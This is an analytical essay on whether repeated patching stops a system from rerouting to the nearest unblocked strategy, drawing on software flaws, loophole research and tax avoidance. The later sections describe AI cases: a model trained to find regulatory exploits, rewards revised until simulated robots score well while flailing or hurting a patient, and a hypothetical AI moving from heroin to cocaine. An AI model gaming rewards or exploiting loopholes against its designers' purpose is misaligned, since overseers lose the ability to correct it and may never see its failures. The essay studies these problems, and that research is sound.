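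People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. A statistical model that fitted the data estimated about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws. But half of the old flaws that were found took more than two and a half years to find.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so part of the decline they found might reflect less searching. If a first fix was faulty, they still treated the flaw as ending on the date of that fix, and they counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. The results therefore suggest that the stock of old flaws was shrinking, but they don't show that each patch worked. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla had found no convincing decline in three of the four operating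 systems it examined.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and also examined nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. Security improves as people find flaws in code that stays the same, while new code brings new flaws. An AI that keeps gaining capabilities is more like a program that keeps gaining code than one whose code stays the same, so the decline in old flaws doesn't tell us how long patches to the AI will last.

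### Removing a class of flaws

A program with a *memory-safety* flaw can read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. The programming languages C and C++ largely leave it to programmers to prevent this. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors automatically, in part by accepting only code that the language's rules can show to be safe, which is closer to an allowlist than to a list of known mistakes.

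Google has increasingly used memory-safe languages for new code in Android, its phone operating system. According to Google (2024), memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws became more common. The security company ThreatDown reported 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and Google estimated 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had recorded by September. Together, the shares and counts imply that Android's total fell from about 293 vulnerabilities to 150 between 2019 and 2024, while flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. People may have searched harder for those other flaws, or new features may have introduced them. Removing most of the memory-safety flaws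 greatly reduced the total but left many others to patch.

Google achieved this without rewriting all its old code. Google (2024) explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that the number in old code falls exponentially as people find and fix them. Once new code stops adding memory-safety flaws, the number left gradually falls. But Ozment and Schechter found that the exponential pattern didn't fit OpenBSD. Google also made its remaining C and C++ code safer during the same period, so the change of language may not explain the whole improvement.

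Google (2025) reports that the density of memory-safety flaws in its Rust code is 1,000 times lower than in its C and C++ code. Rust code can still have these flaws because programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe" to do things the usual rules forbid. In 2025, Google found a serious memory-safety flaw in an image decoder that used unsafe Rust. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google caught the flaw before any public release, and a separate protection in Android would have made it unexploitable anyway.

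Attackers can also move to a different target. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, which they take as a sign that stronger browser defences work. Attackers still escaped the *sandbox*, the barrier that separates a browser from the rest of a device, but every escape the group analysed in 2025 went through the operating system or hardware components, not through a general flaw in the sandbox. Attackers may also have become better at hiding, so the drop in browser attacks could be smaller than it looks.

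### AI systems that search for flaws

Stone recommends *variant analysis*, looking for flaws similar to a reported one before attackers find them. AI could make this search much easier for both sides. Charrier and colleagues expect that in 2026 attackers will use AI to find flaws and develop exploits faster, and defenders will use AI agents to find flaws and help patch them before anyone exploits them.

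Early reports describe both attackers and defenders using AI to find software flaws. In May 2026, Google announced the first known case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to Backlist's *Google reports first AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild* (2026). A comment on the forum Hacker News quotes a claim that OpenAI's security tool independently recognized the patterns behind four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a networking program. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither establishes that the flaws were variants of ones already patched. They suggest that AI can find flaws, but they don't measure how well it gets around a particular fix.

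Which side searches first may matter as much as how able each side is. Li and Paxson found that attackers who watch open-source projects can often see a fix weeks or months before the public learns of the flaw. The fix shows them where to look for similar flaws. Defenders can reduce this advantage by searching for variants before they publish the patch. Similarly, an AI's designers could use another system to look for close substitutes for a behavior before they prohibit it.

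### How far the comparison applies to an AI's own goal

Attackers, not the flawed program itself, look for ways around a software patch, much as a user rewords a request until a chatbot complies. A software vendor can't change what attackers want, but when a patched AI does the searching itself, its designers can at least try to change the goal that makes the search worthwhile.

Attackers choose similar flaws partly to save effort, because they can reuse much of their work on the first flaw. Stone found that some exploits in 2020 needed changes to only a line or two of code. The AI in the heroin story chose cocaine because it had the next-highest score, not to save effort. The variant counts therefore show that incomplete fixes leave close substitutes available, but not how often an AI would score those substitutes highest. Trained models that explore only near their present behaviour are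 more like the attackers, because similar solutions are easier for them to reach.

Software often has a clearer specification too. The rule that a program shouldn't write outside its own memory doesn't depend on settling any question about human values, and a computer can check it automatically. Some goals for AI systems are equally clear, such as not editing a file to pass the coding problems in *Countdown-Code*, but "make people happy without doing anything terrible" is not. Charrier and colleagues note that even in software, design flaws are harder for vendors to detect, because the program is doing what its designers built it to do.

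Finally, a vendor can usually still repair its software after an attack, though some customers may already have been harmed. The repair can be slow to reach users. Google describes a case in which a researcher reported a flaw in a phone's graphics component in July 2022, and the chip designer ARM fixed it in October. Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but Android didn't include the fix until April 2023. A company that runs an AI on its own servers may have an advantage over a software vendor here, because it can often apply a patch for all its users at once. It keeps that advantage only while the AI's failures are recoverable and the AI can't stop the company from changing it.

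## How people follow the letter of a rule

People often have reasons to respect the purpose of a rule, unlike attackers looking for ways around a software patch. They may agree with its aim, fear punishment or want others to think well of them. Arbital therefore limits its claim to cases where people expect no legal or social penalty for obeying the letter of a law but not its spirit. In those cases, if the law bans a profitable practice, people very often move to a similar one that barely complies. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the nearest unblocked strategy argument applies to at least some real agents, but he warns that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

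### Moral wiggle room

In an experiment reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and an anonymous partner $1. Option B gave them $5 each. When choosers could see all these amounts, 74% chose B, the fair option.

In a second version, choosers still knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, but they didn't know what their partner would get. There was a 50% chance that the partner's payments were the same as before and a 50% chance that they were swapped, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button. According to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), 44% of choosers didn't click it. When the partner's payments were in fact the same as before, only 37% of choosers picked B.

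Dana and colleagues conclude that many people in the first version were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair to themselves or others. Uncertainty gave them "moral wiggle room" to act selfishly without that discomfort.

The experiment did not forbid the selfish option, but guilt and embarrassment can work like a penalty term. They make taking $6 less appealing when you know that your partner will get only $1. The closest alternative is to take the $6 without finding out what your partner will get. If your partner does get only $1, the money is divided just as it would have been if you had known. Similarly, penalizing an AI only for harm it has predicted could give it a reason not to predict harm.

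#### Replications and the size of the effect

The button was a possible weakness in the experiment, because clicking it took a little effort and people tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, so choosers had to open one whether or not they wanted to know. The experimenters also couldn't tell who had chosen what. They found much the same result, but only 27 of the 54 students made choices, as the rest were the partners.

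Larger studies have followed. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, tested 1,698 Americans online. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same people choose both with full information and with the option to stay ignorant. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, meta-analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. The data came from 22 articles, eight of them unpublished, according to the British Psychological Society. Including unpublished work helps because journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

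| Study | Fair choices with full information | Fair choices when people could stay ignorant | People who stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Robbett and colleagues, partner's politics unknown | 72% | 51% | About two-thirds across the experiment |
| Tho Pesch and colleagues, with a charity as the partner | 77% | 65% | 23% |
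| Vu and colleagues, combined studies | 55% | 39% | 40% |

The original experiment found a 37-point fall in fair choices, more than twice the 15.6 points in the meta-analysis. Its ignorance rate was typical, though. Grossman and Hua calculated a median of 44% across 14 studies, with rates from 16% to 73%. Small changes in the setting can matter a great deal. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they saw the partner's payments by default. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

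#### How many people are looking for an excuse

Someone who doesn't click the button may be avoiding guilt or just not paying attention. Two members of the meta-analysis team address this in *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, an article in Scientific American. People who chose to learn the consequences were seven percentage points more likely to be fair than people who were simply told them. The team infers that the people who looked were already more altruistic on average, and that some of the others wanted an excuse.

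These averages allow a rough estimate of how many people reroute. If 60% of people look and 62% of those are fair, then about 37 in every 100 people look and are fair. When everyone has the information, 55 in every 100 are fair, so the other 18 must come from the 40 who would have stayed ignorant. A little under half of those 40 would therefore have been fair if told the consequences, but almost none are fair when they can avoid knowing. This assumes that people who look would behave the same way if they were told.

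Tho Pesch and colleagues could observe this directly because they tested the same people twice, once with full information and once with the option to stay ignorant. About 17% were fair with full information and selfish when they could stay ignorant, and about 3% did the reverse. Another 61% were fair both times, and 19% were selfish both times.

But some of the 17% may not have been looking for an excuse. Whatever the reason someone stays ignorant, the option that pays them more is the obvious choice. The researchers also asked people to divide money between two charities, with nothing for themselves. These people had no selfish choice to excuse, but 20% still stayed ignorant. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13% didn't look.

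Only about 21% of the decisions to stay ignorant in the original setting came from people who fully fitted the excuse-seeking pattern, meaning that they looked in the other settings and were fair when they had full information. About a third of the decisions fitted inattention better, and about 19% fitted a dislike of difficult trade-offs. The percentages are approximate because the researchers inferred these motives from patterns of choice.

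### Loopholes in childhood and later

A loophole depends on the wording of a request, unlike moral wiggle room, which depends on not knowing the facts. Someone who uses a loophole understands what the speaker meant but acts on another possible meaning. In Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman's *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (2021), one parent describes telling a child to stop jumping on "that couch", after which the child began jumping on the other one.

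Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. Parents said that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so before, typically every few days to every few weeks. The behaviour usually began at age five or six and was most common at seven or eight. Among the 62 children who had stopped, it had faded at nine or ten on average. Parents may have forgotten or missed some cases, and older children may have become better at hiding them.

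Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that loopholes are useful when two people want different things and both giving in and refusing would have bad consequences. Suppose a parent tells a child not to jump on one couch, and the child could jump on another instead. Jumping on the first couch is worth 10 points to the child, and jumping on the second is worth 9. The child loses 15 points for open defiance and 5 for using the loophole. Obeying therefore gives the child 0 points, defying the parent gives −5 and switching couches gives 4. If the parent punished the loophole as severely as defiance, switching would give −6 and the child would do best to obey.

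People seem to expect a lighter punishment for using a loophole than for refusing. Bridgers and colleagues gave 55 adults short stories in which a child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 3 (a lot of trouble), the adults rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower than refusal. They also expected the parent to be less upset and more amused. In a pilot study with 20 children, those aged four to six put the difference at about 0.6 points and those aged six to ten at about 1.2. One child explained that a loophole was "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

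*Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, confirms that children expect using a loophole to lead to less trouble than refusing. Children also predicted that others would use loopholes more when their goals conflicted with a parent's, and they became better at inventing loopholes as they grew older. However, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) found in *Skirting the Sacred* that people judge loopholes more harshly when they involve a moral violation.

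Adults use loopholes too. Bridgers and colleagues mention workers and soldiers who deliberately misunderstood orders they hated but didn't dare disobey. In a more ordinary case, a worker whose boss asks for "some paper" in the printer adds a single sheet. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this story, among others, to show that some language models can use loopholes as well.

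### Judging by the letter or by the purpose

A loophole works only if whoever enforces the rule goes by its wording. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), named after Hart's example, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida asked ordinary people whether someone had broken a rule when the person's behaviour violated its wording, its purpose, both or neither. Both affected the answers, but wording had more influence. People gave more weight to purpose in conditions that encouraged quick judgments, and more to wording when they had reason to think analytically.

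In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues found the same general preference for wording across 15 countries, although its strength varied considerably. Legal experts followed the wording more closely than other people did. The researchers also had pairs of people play a game that rewarded them for interpreting a rule the same way without talking to each other. The reward made them rely more on the literal meaning, probably because both could identify it even if they disagreed about what was fair.

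When several officials have to apply a rule consistently, its text gives them something to agree on. That is a good reason for judges to follow the letter, but it also makes the rule easier to get around, because someone who wants to avoid it can read the same text and predict what the officials will allow.

Even when people go by a rule's wording to decide whether someone broke it, they may still consider its purpose when deciding how to respond. Research by Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw, cited by Bridgers and colleagues, found that between ages four and ten, children increasingly favour leniency for someone who breaks a rule's letter but respects its spirit.

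### Tax avoidance

Tax law gives people a strong incentive to look for substitutes for whatever is taxed, and they can hire professionals to find them. In Britain, employers and employees pay national insurance contributions on wages. In the 1990s, many payments in kind were exempt, so some employers paid bonuses in gold bars, which employees could quickly sell. The government extended the charge to gold, and employers turned to other goods, such as diamonds and fine wine. As with drug laws that list individual molecules, each addition left similar goods exempt.

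The government later adopted a broader category, "readily convertible assets", which covers most things an employee can easily turn into cash. Some employers instead put money into trusts, which lent it to employees on terms that made repayment unlikely. Parliament acted against these arrangements in 2011. All these schemes used different methods to produce the outcome the government objected to, in which employees ended up with spendable money and less tax to pay.

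The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet calls it "creative compliance" when people use the letter of a law to defeat its purpose without technically breaking it. Unlike tax evaders, who conceal income or lie about it, these people can describe the whole arrangement openly and claim that it is legal.

#### Rules based on purpose

Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, which allows the authorities to cancel a tax advantage even if the arrangement satisfies every specific rule. Britain's version, introduced in 2013, covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax law concerned. An independent panel gives opinions on possible cases, and its first, in 2017, concerned another scheme to reward employees with gold. This time the employees also took on an obligation to pay money to a trust in the future, which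 was meant to remove the tax charge. The panel concluded the arrangement wasn't reasonable.

The legal scholar David Weisbach argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a general rule against tax avoidance lets the specific rules stay simple. Suppose a short rule taxes 999 transactions in 1,000 correctly but taxes one unusual kind too lightly. The mistake would hardly matter if taxpayers didn't respond to it, but they have a reason to rearrange their affairs to fit the unusual case, so it may soon become common. With only specific rules, legislators have to deal with every such case in advance, and the law grows longer. A general rule removes much of the reward for seeking out these cases, so legislators can leave most of them alone.

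This reasoning also applies to patches for an AI. Designers can write fewer exceptions if something else reliably rejects plans that defeat the designers' purpose, but they then depend on its judgment being good.

#### Whether purpose-based rules work

A Canadian case shows that a general rule can cover a workaround that a specific rule misses. Canada limits a company's use of past losses to reduce its tax after someone else acquires control of it. The formal test of control depends mainly on who has enough votes to elect the board. In *Deans Knight*, an investor used a contract to get many of the benefits of control without acquiring a majority of the votes. In 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada applied the general anti-avoidance rule and denied the company the tax advantage.

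One case doesn't show how many schemes people abandon because a general rule exists. Johansson, Skeie and colleagues studied tax avoidance more broadly for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Their *Tax Planning by Multinational Firms* (2017) found that where anti-avoidance rules were stronger, multinationals shifted less profit to low-tax countries, but that these rules also raised firms' compliance costs. The study combined several kinds of rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of general ones.

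The main objection to purpose-based rules is that people can't tell in advance what they forbid. In *Deans Knight*, the dissenting judge argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a formal test of control and that the majority had made the law less certain. A business that can't predict its tax may give up an ordinary investment as well as an abusive scheme. Weisbach replies in *Ten Truths About Tax Shelters* (2002) that tax planning of this kind produces nothing of value to society, so discouraging it does little harm. That reply doesn't cover genuine business near the boundary of the rule. Britain's rule protects more of this business by catching only clearly unreasonable arrangements, but it also misses milder avoidance.

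McBarnet and Whelan argue in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) that when legislators adopt a broad principle, the people it affects press for detailed guidance on what it permits. If officials supply the guidance and feel bound by it, advisers can work around it as they would a detailed rule.

### Who reroutes and who doesn't

People who share a rule's aim gain little by getting around it. A parent who wants a quiet park has no reason to bring in a noisy vehicle, even if the rule technically allows it. In tho Pesch and colleagues' experiment, people made choices in two settings, one where the consequences were plain and one where they could avoid learning them. Those who were fair in both settings scored highest on a separate measure of concern for others, and those who were selfish in both scored lowest. Those who were fair when the consequences were plain, but did not find them out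 when they had the choice, scored in between.

Fear of punishment can also keep people from switching to a loophole if the judge considers the purpose of the rule. The child in the couch example stops using the loophole once it brings the same punishment as defiance. But this depends on what the judge can establish, and ignorance can still work as an excuse. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, which found that ignorance can protect people from blame even when others know they chose not to find out.

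Concern for appearances is less reliable, because it restrains people only until they have a good excuse. Robbett and colleagues ran an experiment just before the 2022 US midterm elections and told some participants which party their partner supported. With full information, fewer than 20% acted selfishly towards a supporter of their own party, compared with 40% towards an opponent. When they could stay ignorant, selfish choices rose by 32 percentage points towards their own side and by 21 towards the other. Participants were equally likely to avoid the information whichever party their partner supported. Some of the extra generosity towards their own side therefore seems to have come from a wish to look or feel loyal, not from concern for what the partner received.

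People who feel no pressure to behave well don't need an excuse. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* suggests this may be true of some bribery, where the people involved may not see taking the largest bribe as a serious violation.

The AI in the heroin story is most like a taxpayer who cares only about the letter of the law. A person forbidden to give people heroin might still hesitate to give them cocaine, but the AI has no reason to, because it feels no guilt and has no reputation to protect.

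## Whether repeated patching can end

Patching an AI that follows only the letter of its rules has *converged* when the option it most prefers, among those the rules still allow, is acceptable. Some bad options may remain, but the AI has no reason to choose them, so the designers don't need to forbid anything more.

Patching may converge only for the system as it is now, or also for every more capable version of it. In the heroin story, patching had converged at the AI's current level of capability when it went back to helping landladies with the garbage, but the AI planned to alter human brains once it became more capable.

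Patching can also end with a useless system. If designers forbid every action, they rule out the good options along with the bad ones. Successful patching therefore has to leave an option that is useful as well as acceptable.

### Cases where patching must end

In the simplest case, a system has a finite number of options and each patch removes the one it just chose, so patching is guaranteed to end. It takes at most one patch for each bad option that scores higher than the best acceptable one. If heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and funny jokes 10, two patches are enough.

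This bound requires no insight from the designers, but it is often too large to help. A plan with 40 yes-or-no details has about 1.1 trillion versions. Even if only one version in a thousand were bad and outranked the acceptable ones, designers who added one patch per second would need about 35 years to block them all.

#### Learning a rule from a short list

Computer scientists who study learning get a much smaller bound by assuming that the correct rule is one of a finite list of candidates. In the *halving algorithm*, the learner starts with all of them. For each new plan, every candidate rule votes on whether the plan is acceptable, and the learner follows the majority. If the majority turns out to be wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. It never discards the correct rule, so with $N$ candidates

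$$\text{mistakes} \le \log_2 N$$

Suppose a cleaning robot classifies objects by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they are fragile. It must not break any object with a certain combination of these features, but it doesn't know which combination. There are 1,024 kinds of object, and also 1,024 candidate rules, since each feature either matters or doesn't. Forbidding one kind of object at a time could take 1,024 patches, but the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes. This bound holds whatever order the objects come in, which is important because the plans an optimizer produces aren't a random sample.

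The improvement depends on having a short list of candidates. If the forbidden objects could be any set of the 1,024 kinds, there would be $2^{1024}$ candidate rules, and the bound would return to 1,024 mistakes. The same problem arises if human values are complex, as Yudkowsky claims. If it takes a million bits to pick out the correct rule, the algorithm may make a million mistakes.

Repeated patching is guaranteed to end only if the correct rule is on the list and someone corrects every mistake, including the learner's refusals of harmless plans. An ad hoc patch doesn't use such a list, so a failure rules out one plan, or one class of plans, and gives the system no information about the rest.

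#### Searching for counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* is a method that can write small programs automatically. One component proposes a program, and a checker looks for an input that makes it fail. The next proposal has to work on every such input found so far.

Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers. The first proposal always returns the first number, so it fails on the inputs 1 and 2. The next always returns the second number and fails on 2 and 1. Another proposal compares the numbers and returns the larger, and the checker proves that no input makes it fail. If there are finitely many candidate programs, this process must end with either a correct program or proof that no candidate is correct. This is because each counterexample rules out at least the program that failed on it.

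The guarantee requires an exact definition of success and a checker that can cover every possible input. All the failures also happen in testing, before anyone relies on the program. Designers who wait for an AI to do something objectionable have no exact definition of success and no safe test in which to find the failures first.

#### Cutting away part of the range

*Cutting-plane methods* work on options that vary continuously. Suppose a robot can safely carry up to 40 kilograms, but its designers know only that the limit is between 0 and 100. They test 50 kilograms, find it too heavy, and rule out everything above 50 as well. If they keep testing the middle of the remaining range, they can locate the limit to within a kilogram in seven tests total.

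When options vary in many dimensions, the method tests the centre of gravity of the region that could still contain an acceptable solution. If that point fails, the feedback shows which side of it contains no acceptable solution, and the method removes that side. If the region is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents, each cut removes at least $1/e$ of its volume, or about 37%.

In 20 dimensions, an acceptable region one-third as wide as the whole space fills about one part in 3.5 billion of its volume. The method finds this region after at most 47 failed tests, whereas the earlier calculation for small bans gave a minimum of about 3.5 billion.

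An optimizer tries the plan with the highest score, which often lies at the edge of what the rules allow rather than in the middle. If the robot earns more points for heavier loads, it will try 100 kilograms, then 99 after someone forbids 100, and could fail 60 times before it reaches 40. Telling it that 100 kilograms is "too heavy" hardly helps, because that rules out only loads of 100 or more. In a rich domain, the acceptable plans may not form a convex region, so a cut that removes bad plans could also remove some acceptable ones.

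### What can keep patching from ending

These bounds assume that the options stay the same. If a system keeps gaining abilities, the number of gaps in its rules may settle above zero. Suppose designers close 20% of the gaps each year and new abilities open ten more. The number of gaps will approach 50, because at that level designers close ten a year, as many as the new abilities open. Software behaves somewhat like this when developers fix flaws in old code but introduce others in new code.

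New abilities can also make a list of candidate rules incomplete. If an AI can only administer substances, a list of rules about administering them may include the correct one. Once the AI can alter genes, every rule on the list may be wrong.

Patching could still converge at every later level if what worked at a lower level carried over. On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses the term *correlated coverage* for domains where a system that gets some parts right can be expected to get the others right too. He suggests that we could see AI alignment as a search for safety measures that fall in such domains and together make a powerful AI safe without endless patching.

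#### Patches that create new reasons

A pure prohibition never raises the score of another plan, though it can move a bad one to the top of the ranking. Many real patches do more than prohibit. For example, the designers of a warehouse AI might give it 5 points for every blocked fire exit it clears. The AI could then earn points by blocking exits and clearing them again. If patches can add such incentives, even a finite list of options no longer limits how many patches the designers will need, because a patch that fixes one problem may bring back an earlier one.

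#### Failures that nobody sees

Suppose 100 bad plans score higher than any acceptable one, and the designers would notice 90 of them. After at most 90 patches, the system settles on one of the ten they wouldn't notice, and they see nothing wrong from then on.

Designers remove the bad plans they notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those they haven't noticed. A long period without observed failures is therefore weak evidence that patching has converged, unless the designers have some independent way to look for failures.

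#### Failures that nobody can undo

A bound on the number of failures is reassuring only if people can recover from each one. Suppose every round of patching carries a 2% chance of an irreversible failure, independent of the other rounds. The chance of getting through 50 rounds safely is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. The halving algorithm may make 20 mistakes if it starts with about a million candidate rules, and at the same risk per mistake the chance of surviving all of them would be about 67%. To have a 95% chance of getting through 50 rounds, the designers would need to reduce the risk to about 0.1% per round.

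As in the earlier example of growing capability, if the risk starts at 2% and halves with each patch, the total risk stays below 4% however many patches are needed. Designers can therefore tolerate a long series of patches if they find most failures in tests or if the failures become less dangerous quickly enough.

### An experiment with simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* examines whether the cycle of finding and patching loopholes ends in practice. Its researchers built 72 simulated settings in which a language model earns points by writing plans under a set of regulations. Thirty-two use real rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and share sales by company insiders, with the amendments that closed known loopholes removed. Another 20 are invented and have planted loopholes, and the last 20 put the same loopholes in fictional worlds, such as a magical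 academy.

In each round, the model reads the regulations, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, then writes six plans. A second language model works out what each plan would lead to and calculates its score, using details of the setting that the first model can't see. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other well-formed plan earns

$$R = \eta + q$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the plan ranks against the others in its round. The value of $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour that produced the better plans. The second model also writes a patch for each successful exploit, and the patch applies from the next round on.

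#### How many real loopholes the model found

The researchers never told the model to look for loopholes. After ten rounds in each of the historical settings, its exploits matched 61.25% of the real amendments on average (recall), and 90.85% of the exploits it found matched a real amendment (precision). The researchers compared these results with those of other methods that could also write 60 plans.

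| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 plans in one pass, with no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, but no training | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% |

A model that never saw a patch still found more than half of the loopholes, so the recall figure mostly measures how easy they were to find rather than how often a patch sends a model to a neighbouring exploit. Reading the patches without further training was even less productive than ignoring them. The researchers conclude that the search keeps moving to new weaknesses because of training.

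That conclusion has less support outside the historical settings. In the invented settings, reinforcement learning had a recall of 51.95%, about the same as the best alternative. In the fictional settings it reached 52.10%, while writing all the plans in one pass reached 60.60%. The researchers say this is because each of these settings concentrates on a planted loophole, so little is left to discover once a model finds it. The model may also have read about the historical loopholes before the experiment, which would have made them easier to find.

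A single broad plan can raise recall considerably. In the airline setting, one plan combined several tricks, including booking a flight with a stopover at the real destination and skipping the last leg. It matched nine of the ten real amendments.

The researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, which delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed overall recall. They also tried to restrain the training itself in three settings. The most effective change, making the model's output less varied, reduced average recall from 70% to 57%.

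#### What happened over 100 rounds

The table gives the results of the 100-round runs mentioned earlier, which used five of the historical settings.

| Setting | Exploits found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
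| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New exploits never stopped appearing, so the researchers conclude that discovery and patching do not converge. But in most settings scores peaked early and then declined, so the patches seem to have lowered the scores that exploits could reach.

The last column also complicates the conclusion, because in four settings none of the final plans passed, presumably because they broke a patch or were badly formed. The patches may by then have blocked everything the model could think of, at least for one round. With only six plans per round, this is very little evidence of convergence, and the pass rate doesn't show whether honest plans would still have passed. The experiment shows that 100 rounds of automatically written patches did not resolve the problem in these settings, but not that more rounds or better patches would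 fail.

To test how well exploits survived as patches accumulated, the researchers pooled the exploits from all the methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds. Many exploits from combining and altering plans failed together after a few shared patches. Those from reinforcement learning lasted markedly longer, although individual exploits of both kinds took a similar number of patches to stop. One patch can therefore stop several exploits that look independent, but this worked less well against the model that had trained under patches.

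The drug-patent setting also shows how long a real series of patches can last. In the United States, a patent dispute can delay approval of a cheaper generic drug by 30 months, and companies once obtained several such delays in a row. The simulation's first patch matched a 2003 law that allowed only one delay per application. The next patches matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision that allowed antitrust challenges to payments for delaying generic drugs. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026.

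#### How far the results generalize

The researchers chose the historical regulations because people had already found loopholes in them, so the results don't show how common loopholes are in rules generally. The reward may also have encouraged the model to keep searching, since it pays extra for beating the previous best score. But that can't explain everything, because in the airline setting the best score came in round 0, and the model still found 65 exploits even though no later plan earned the extra reward.

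A larger concern is that one language model predicted the consequences, calculated the scores, wrote the patches and judged which exploits matched real amendments. In checks of parts of its work, people agreed with its matching on 93 of 100 pairs, and 89.8% of their ratings accepted the actions it identified in a plan. These checks make the recall figures more credible, but they don't show that the simulated consequences were realistic or that the patches were as good as an expert's.

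The experiment also gives some idea of how easily failures could go unnoticed. When the researchers asked the trained model to review the exploits it had found, it flagged only 37% of them on average.

### Revising rewards for simulated robots

Repeated revision looks more successful in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares ways of improving the reward functions that train simulated robots. A language model writes several candidate reward functions as code, a robot trains under each one, and the model revises the one that produced the highest success rate. In one example, eight candidate rewards for training a robot arm to press a button produced success rates from 0% to 89%, and the model revised the best one in the next round.

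A revision, unlike a patch, can change any part of the reward, and some methods keep the previous reward unless a new one does better. The tasks stay fixed, a benchmark measures success, and a failed attempt in simulation harms nobody. The mathematical guarantees hold under similar conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also improved with an updated proxy when people could judge what mattered and respond in time.

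Even under these conditions, extra rounds didn't always help. The researchers gave one method 16 attempts on each of ten robot-arm tasks and varied how many it made per round. Several rounds of revision did better than a single round of 16 on three tasks, but the number of rounds made little difference on the other seven. Further revisions also helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms in the reward.

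The researchers also compared the revised rewards with the benchmark's own reward function, which the language model couldn't see. They tested four methods on the same ten tasks, giving 40 combinations. Over five rounds, the revised reward became significantly more similar to the benchmark's in one combination and less similar in ten. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a different reward can still train good behaviour, but it suggests that revision didn't gradually recover the goal behind the benchmark.

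Revision can also converge on a high score without producing acceptable behaviour. Two of the researchers reviewed recordings of simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the reviewers judged all nine unnatural, with some flailing wildly. In another task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

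### Eurisko and the wargame rules

In the early 1980s, the organizers of a wargame tournament tried to patch their rules against Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko developed new concepts and rules of thumb by modifying the ones it already had. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes using it to design a fleet for a game in the Traveller series. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on futuristic ships, under more than 100 pages of rules.

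*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Eurisko tested its designs in about 10,000 simulated battles. Most players brought about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet usually lost more ships than it destroyed in an exchange of fire, but it had enough ships to absorb the losses. It won the 1981 tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before.

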